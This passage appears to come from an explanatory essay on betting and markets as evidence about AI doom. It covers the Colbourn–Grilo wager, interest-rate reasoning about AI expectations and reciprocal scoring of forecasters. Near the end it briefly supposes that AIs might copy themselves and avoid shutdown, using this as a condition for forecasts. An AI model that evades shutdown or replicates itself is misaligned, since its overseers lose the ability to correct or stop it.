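| Loan at 15% a year | About $420 | Nothing |
| Loan at 10% a year | About $355 | Nothing |
| Loan at 5% a year | About $300 | Nothing |

Any of these loans is better than the bet, however likely doom is, because neither a loan nor the bet would have to be repaid after the end of the world. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow more cheaply or draw on savings.

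Suppose Colbourn is in that position and values $250 now as much as $300 in 2030, which is equivalent to 5% a year. If he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is *p*, he expects to repay (1 − *p*) × $500, which is less than $300 only if *p* is above 40%. Taking the bet for financial reasons would then imply that he thought doom by 2030 was at least 40% likely.

### Default, collateral and publicity

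Caplan has a similar threshold. If he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, he gains from the bet as long as he thinks the chance of repayment is above 60%. An optimist may therefore worry more about whether the pessimist will pay than about whether the world will end, since a person who expects to die has a reason to spend everything. Annan's experience with the Russian physicists suggests that this worry is reasonable.

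Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. He calculated that the bet would beat an investment in shares if he received at least 60% of the promised money, and he expected to receive about 90%.

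Other people offered Colbourn similar bets if he could secure them against a building. He replied that he had heard of legal advice that such a contract would be unenforceable. Collateral also defeats the purpose of the bet. If the pessimist has to lock up $500 to receive $250, he has less to spend before the catastrophe he expects than if he had refused the bet. He would do better to spend some of the $500 directly.

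A commenter pointed out that the advance is worth nothing to a pessimist who dies before spending it. Colbourn answered that PauseAI would spend it trying to prevent the catastrophe, and that money was worth more than twice as much to the group now as it would be in 2028.

Colbourn also said that his major motivation was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, but he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, a rate that could rise. Critics thought he was accepting a poor deal to advertise his cause. A bet made for that reason is less useful as evidence of belief. He denied that the deal was poor, since he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

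The discussion under the bet was more informative than its odds, because in it Colbourn gave about a 50% chance that doom would mean he never had to repay Grilo. If people are still alive at the end of 2027, Grilo will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Colbourn did, so the result will favour Grilo's view by 2 to 1. That would be modest evidence, but it would arrive on a fixed date and without a catastrophe.

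### Whether believers should borrow heavily

Caplan writes that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He says doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously. That criticism is fair only of people who expect doom soon.

The median concerned participant in the 2023 study gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 0.3% a year. That risk makes borrowing more attractive by as much as an interest rate cut from 5% to 4.7%, which is too small to persuade many people to borrow more. Even if all the risk fell within the first 20 years, it would be only about 1.1% a year.

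The argument has more force against somebody who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%. Suppose that doubling her spending always adds the same amount to her well-being, and that without the threat she would spend the same amount each year. With the threat, she should plan to spend about twice as much now as in 2030. She could do some of this by saving less, and she wouldn't want to borrow so much that she would be ruined if she survived. At a 90% chance of doom, she should plan to spend about ten times as much now as in 2030, and Caplan's "massively" becomes a reasonable description.

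People may also want things that extra spending can't buy. A parent who fears for her children might prefer to work on AI safety, and someone with a small chance of preventing the catastrophe might give the borrowed money away, as Colbourn did. Caplan's test would be fairer if he looked for any large change in how people use their time and money. Someone who sees a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years would still need to explain why they pay the maximum into a pension.

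### What interest rates imply about expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test whether markets expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be much richer in the future, or to be dead, have less reason to save now. When people want to save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more, so either expectation should raise real interest rates.

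A standard economic formula combines these effects:

> *r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *ρ* is impatience, the return people want for waiting even when nothing else changes. *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the expected growth of each person's spending. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. When *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

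The table gives the rates that follow if *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1.

| What people expect | *δ* | *g* | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary economy | 0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| A 5% chance of extinction every year | 5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 15% | 16% |

The concerned group's median view would therefore hardly affect interest rates even if every investor shared it. The test works better on people who expect an upheaval soon.

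Uncertainty about whether AI will change much also weakens the effect. Suppose investors give a 20% chance that, within 30 years, everybody will be dead or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. They should pay about 20% less for a bond that returns their money in 30 years, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50% chance of the same outcome within ten years would add about 7 points to the annual yield on a ten-year bond.

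*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this reasoning in an appendix to conclude that investors think transformative AGI by 2043 is improbable. Later yields fit that conclusion for the near future. During 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2% a year over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. Those yields are hard to reconcile with a general belief that AI had an even chance of ending or transforming the world within a decade.

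Real interest rates are much less informative about smaller or later risks. Ten-year real yields were above 4% in 2000, when few investors were thinking about AGI, and about −1% in 2021. Government debt, ageing populations and central banks can all move rates by more than the 0.7 points in the 30-year example. A rise in yields today might reflect expectations about AI, or the large sums that companies are borrowing to build data centres.

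Studying changes over short periods can remove some of these other influences. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and reported in 2025 that long-term yields fell on average. On the simple theory, the fall implies that investors reacted to better AI by expecting slower growth in their spending or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. So few releases can't rule out other explanations, but the result doesn't suggest that each new model frightened investors or convinced them that a boom was coming.

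The theory is also open to objections. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth, but nobody has comparable data on a population that expected extinction. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers rates. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, average growth is a poor guide to what ordinary savers expect to spend.

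Investors may also be wrong. Someone who thinks so could borrow at a fixed rate for 30 years, or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. The trade would pay well if other investors later came to expect a boom or a catastrophe. But if they didn't notice the danger before it killed them, someone who foresaw it would make no profit, and so would have little reason to correct the market.

*Betting on AI risk* addresses Tyler Cowen's question of why people who strongly believe AI will end the world don't act on that belief in the market. One common answer is that they did, and got rich by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Those profits support their belief that AI would become important, but optimists who expected this too made the same profits. Interest rates have a similar limitation, because a sharp rise could mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill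 everyone. It would be evidence of an approaching upheaval, but not specifically of a catastrophe.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring lets researchers reward forecasters for their views on extinction itself. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021 for questions whose answers nobody will know in time. Researchers ask one group of skilled forecasters to predict the median estimate of another skilled group, and pay them according to how close they come. The groups can't communicate while they work.

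Suppose a forecaster knows only that the other group's members are careful, well informed and trying as hard as she is. Her best guess about their estimate is probably the one she would reach from the evidence herself. This gives her a reason to study the question properly, and the researchers can pay her within weeks instead of waiting until 2100.

Karger and his colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. The 2022 tournament used it for long-run questions. It is a sensible way to reward effort when the only alternative is to pay everyone the same.

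The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement, which is not always accurate. If both groups expect each other to say 1%, everyone who says 1% earns full marks, and the same would be true of 20%. A forecaster who finds a convincing new reason to think the risk is 10% can expect to lose money by saying so, unless she believes the other group will find it too. Forecasters may also remember a published figure, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, and repeat it because they expect others to do the same.

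Two groups forecasting next month's oil price can independently reach similar estimates from the same evidence. People who disagree about extinction interpret the evidence so differently that the correct response depends on whose estimate they must predict. A forecaster in 2022 would have needed to say about 3% to match the AI experts and 0.38% to match the superforecasters. The researcher's choice of reference group therefore partly determines the answer.

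Some forecasters defer to one another even without such a reward. In the 2023 study, one sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher, and cited the "wisdom of the crowds". Deferring can be reasonable if the others reached their views independently, but if they were also deferring, their agreement adds little evidence.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by asking for reasons and conditional forecasts along with the estimates. One group could predict now what the other will say in 2030 if METR finds that AIs can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and what it will say if METR doesn't. In 2030 the researchers could check the finding and the reaction. They would learn whether forecasters understand what changes their opponents' minds, though not which side is right about the risk.
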